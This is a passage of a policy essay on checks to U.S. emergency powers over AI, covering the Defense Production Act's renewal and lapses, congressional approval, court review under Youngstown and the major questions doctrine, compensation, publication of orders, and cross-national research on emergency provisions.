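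That ease also makes the new condition a weak restraint. If the president wanted to use priority orders for power plants, he could cite the emergency he declared over the bulk-power system in August. The bill could even encourage presidents to prolong emergencies, because the Pentagon's routine rated orders would require an emergency to be in force unless Congress exempted them.

A better trigger would describe the danger. It might require "an imminent or continuing disruption of critical infrastructure" and let a named agency head make the finding for the first 72 hours. A court could then check whether the disruption existed.

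The bill would loosen other parts of the act. Purchases and subsidies above $50 million would no longer need an act of Congress, and officials would have to notify Congress only of those above $100 million. But the president would lose the power to waive notice for large loans and loan guarantees, and agencies would have to report their strategies for using the act. A committee member from an executive agency, instead of the president, would make the finding required for purchases and subsidies. The bill would therefore limit compulsion more than spending, although this year's controversy was about spending.

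### Sunset clauses and the 2025 lapse

A sunset clause ends a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it, so the president needs a majority to keep the power. Without the clause, opponents would need a majority to repeal it, and probably a two-thirds majority if the president objected. The need for renewal gives Congress a regular chance to demand changes, and H.R. 7688 exists largely because the act was about to expire.

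The weakness of this arrangement is that Congress can fail to renew a power that nearly everyone supports. Most of the DPA expired at the end of September 2025, when the government also shut down because Congress hadn't passed a funding law. The lapse lasted until November 12, when U.S. Congress' *Public Law 119-37* (2025) took effect and reopened the government. Agencies couldn't sign new rated contracts for those six weeks, for reasons unrelated to the merits of priority orders.

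The Defense Production Act (DPA) was next due to expire on September 30, 2026. That month's stopgap law, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), extended it to December 11, only 72 days later. Rosenberg (2026), in *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown*, reported on December 7 that lawmakers still had no funding deal. Senate leaders wanted one large package, while House leaders reportedly preferred a separate funding bill. A House draft printed the next day, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), would fund the government until March 19, 2027. Changing the funding date wouldn't by itself renew the DPA, because the September law extended the act in a separate clause with its own date.

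The legal protections for companies that share information about cyber threats also expire on December 11, and banks and utilities want Congress to extend them through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). If both laws lapsed during an attack, companies would have less legal protection when warning one another, and officials would no longer have the power to put hospitals first in line for help.

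If a serious attack has a 5% chance of happening in any year and is equally likely on every day, the chance that it begins during a particular 43-day lapse is about 0.6%. The actual chance may be higher because attackers choose when to strike. A hostile government can read the expiry date in the statute and may prefer to attack during a shutdown, when many federal employees are at home.

The Defense Production Act expired in October 1990, while American troops were gathering in Saudi Arabia, and Congress didn't restore it until the following August, months after the Gulf War ended. President George H. W. Bush kept military orders moving with an executive order based on other statutes, including the selective service law. A civilian agency trying to protect hospitals would have had no comparable substitute.

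Congress could keep most of the benefit of a sunset and remove most of the danger with two changes. It could set the expiry date in the spring, well away from the usual funding deadlines, and, if the act expires during a declared emergency, allow priority orders for that emergency for another 60 days. A president might then declare an emergency just to extend the power, so the extension should be allowed only once.

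### Approval by the legislature

Under the 1976 act, Congress could originally end a national emergency by a vote of both houses that the president couldn't veto. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in another case that such votes are unconstitutional, and Congress then changed the procedure to require a resolution that the president can veto. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to build a border wall. He vetoed the resolution, and the House fell well short of the two-thirds it needed to override him.

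Congressional approval would be a real limit if emergencies ended unless Congress voted to continue them. Members of both parties have proposed this rule for national emergencies, with a limit of 30 days. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman suggested going further by raising the required majority over time. The president could act alone for a week or two and would then need a simple majority for the next two months, 60% for the two months after that, then 70%, and eventually 80%. A small minority could therefore end a long emergency.

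Neither arrangement would delay the first response. Both would also offer little protection against an order that achieved its purpose in the first week, such as one requiring a developer to hand over its model weights. They suit measures that do more harm the longer they last, such as a ban on a widely used model.

### The steel mills and the tariffs

Courts can stop a president who exceeds his powers, and the leading American case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. On April 8, 1952, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills, hours before a strike that he feared would cut off weapons for the Korean War. *Is Mobilization a Major Question?* (Ward 2025) treats the seizure as a use of the Defense Production Act (DPA), but Truman relied on his general powers under the Constitution. On June 2 the Supreme Court ruled against him 6–3.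 The companies got their mills back, and the steelworkers went on strike for 53 days.

Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has become more influential than the Court's main one. He thought a president's power was strongest when Congress had authorized the action, uncertain when Congress was silent, and weakest when Congress had indicated that it opposed the action. In 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labor disputes and decided against it, so Jackson put the steel seizure in the weakest group. The table applies his scheme to AI orders against an American company. The placements are judgments, since no court has ruled on such orders.

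| Order | What Congress has done | Strength of the president's position |
|---|---|---|
| Put hospitals first in line for computing | Authorized priority orders in DPA Title I | Strong |
| Supply a model without its usage rules | Authorized allocation "upon such conditions" as the president thinks necessary | Uncertain |
| Shut down a model that is causing harm | Passed no general law for this | Uncertain, and weaker if Congress votes down a bill that would allow it |
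| Hand over a copy of the weights | Let the general requisition power lapse in 1953 | Weak |

A president may not be able to rely on even a broad law for a very large measure. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court named in 2022, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress for an action of vast economic or political significance. The Court has used this reasoning against a federal ban on evictions and a plan to cancel student debt. The debt plan would have cost $469 billion to $519 billion, about ten times as much as the eviction ban. Ward takes $50 billion as a very rough guide to what counts as major.

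The Court's ruling on emergency tariffs extended this skepticism to a national security statute. Starting in February 2025, President Trump imposed tariffs on most of the world under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president "regulate" imports in an emergency. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided on February 20, 2026, the Court held 6–3 that the power to regulate imports under the Act doesn't include the power to tax them. Three of the six justices in the majority relied partly on the major questions doctrine, while the other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough.

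The tariff ruling threatens some AI orders more than others. A rated order for a few thousand servers is safe, because Title I of the DPA plainly authorizes it and the cost is small. A DPA order that stopped every frontier developer from training new models would be highly vulnerable to legal challenge, because the act doesn't mention anything like it and the cost could far exceed $50 billion. The ruling poses much less of a threat to an emergency order cutting off a foreign thief's access to American data centers, because the emergency economic powers act expressly lets the president block and prohibit foreign transactions.

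### How much courts slow things down

Ward, who works on industrial policy at the Pentagon, worries more about having to fight such cases than about losing them. Few courts have interpreted the DPA. Since 2024, courts have no longer had to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, so the Commerce Department's rules on rated orders are open to challenge. Ward expects companies to sue over any large compulsory order because they owe it to their shareholders to protect their profits. He concludes that a mobilization delayed by years of litigation has failed.

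That fear is somewhat exaggerated, because a lawsuit delays an order only if a court suspends it. A trial judge ruled against Truman three weeks after the seizure, but higher courts let him keep the mills until the final decision, 55 days after he took them. A trade court ruled against the tariffs in May 2025, but the government kept collecting them for almost nine more months. An AI developer could get a faster result from a sympathetic judge, but the government would have a good chance of keeping its order in place throughout a two-week crisis.

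The same facts should worry people on the other side. If courts usually let emergency orders stand until the case ends, their rulings protect the next company more than the first. The government can refund a tariff with interest, but it can't give back the weeks defenders went without Mythos 5 because of the June 2026 export-control order.

Ward's remedy would require few resources. The Pentagon would tell Congress exactly what it expects to do under the act in a major crisis, and Congress would rewrite any wording too vague to support those plans. For AI, Congress could name computing services and access to AI models in Title I and state whether officials may suspend a developer's usage rules. But a judge might read a detailed list as complete and conclude that Congress had rejected everything it left out. A short list introduced by "including" would reduce that risk.

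### Compensation and publication

Having to pay compensation gives a government a reason to take less. It doesn't delay the response, because officials can act first and settle the amount later. But American law compensates fewer people than one might expect. During the First World War, the government requisitioned a steel company's entire output for 1918, and a customer called Omnia lost a contract to buy some of that steel at a low price. The Supreme Court ruled in 1923 that the government owed Omnia nothing, because it had taken the steel and not the contract.

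A bank whose computing job stops to make room for a rated order is in the same position as Omnia, which got no compensation when the government requisitioned steel it had contracted to buy. Officials who decide how many servers to demand therefore don't see the largest cost of their decision. Congress could change this by creating a fund to pay interrupted customers a fixed amount for each day of delay. Full compensation would be fairer, but customers would have a reason to exaggerate their losses, and checking the claims would take years.

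Publishing emergency orders is an even easier safeguard. Reporters could connect the energy money to close elections only because the department announced each project. Priority orders are much less visible, and the main regular account of them is a report to Congress by the interagency DPA Committee. Officials could publish every AI-related order within 30 days, with its legal basis, its end date and the companies affected, and leave out details that would help attackers. Publication can stop misuse only if someone with the power to object reads the order and acts.

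### What cross-national research has found

Nine out of ten national constitutions contain emergency provisions, so researchers can compare how different designs perform. The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt used constitutional texts to build an index of how easily a government can declare an emergency and how much extra power it then gets. In *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022), they combined the index with data on natural disasters and human rights to see whether stronger powers saved lives.

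Bjørnskov and Voigt found that, among disasters of similar severity, more people died in countries whose constitutions gave the executive greater advantages in an emergency. Human rights also suffered more where emergencies were easier to declare. They hadn't expected the result on deaths. They think the most plausible explanation is that some governments use disasters as a pretext to increase their own power.

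These findings are a good reason to doubt that more power automatically means a better response, but they are weaker evidence that emergency powers cause deaths. A state with weak institutions, poor roads and a history of coups may be more likely both to write strong emergency powers into its constitution and to lose many people in an earthquake. Researchers can adjust for income and type of government, but not for everything that matters, and constitutions change too rarely to provide many before-and-after comparisons. Governments also differ in how honestly they count deaths.

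A study of 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 has the same difficulty. The political scientists Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney found that democracy was 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. Some of those emergencies may have caused the decline, but in other cases a leader who already intended to weaken the courts or the press may have declared an emergency as the first step.

The results also apply to some AI emergency powers more than others. The studies mostly cover constitutional powers over citizens, such as censorship and detention, while the DPA is an ordinary statute about contracts with companies. A priority order for servers has little in common with those constitutional powers, but an order that lets officials cut off a model used by hundreds of millions of people is closer to them, because a government could use it to block a service whose output criticized the government.

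### The delay each limit adds

The table orders the limits by how much they slow the first response. The delays are estimates for the United States.

| Limit | Delay before officials can act | What it restrains best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication within 30 days | None | Favoritism and hidden orders | Depends on someone else to object |
| Compensation afterwards | None | Taking more than the emergency requires | Often excludes customers who lose their place |
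| Approval by Congress within 30 days | None | Measures that drag on | Too late for an order that lasts a week |
| Sunset clause | None while the law is in force; total during a lapse | Gradual widening over the years | Can remove the power at a bad moment |
| Judicial review afterwards | None, unless a court suspends the order | Orders that go beyond the statute | The ruling may take months |
| Declaration by the president | Hours to days | Routine use by agencies | A determined president can easily meet it |
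| Trigger that describes the danger | Hours to days, or total if the facts don't fit | Use outside emergencies | May exclude a threat that nobody foresaw |
| Approval by Congress beforehand | Days to weeks | Nearly every kind of misuse | Too slow for most AI emergencies |

Orders that officials can easily reverse, such as a rated order for 400 servers, need only limits that cause no delay. A few hours' delay is worth accepting for an order to copy a model's weights to a second operator, because neither legislators nor courts can recall the file if it leaks. A judge on call could review the evidence the same night, much as judges already approve urgent search warrants by telephone, and could limit who holds the copy and for how long.
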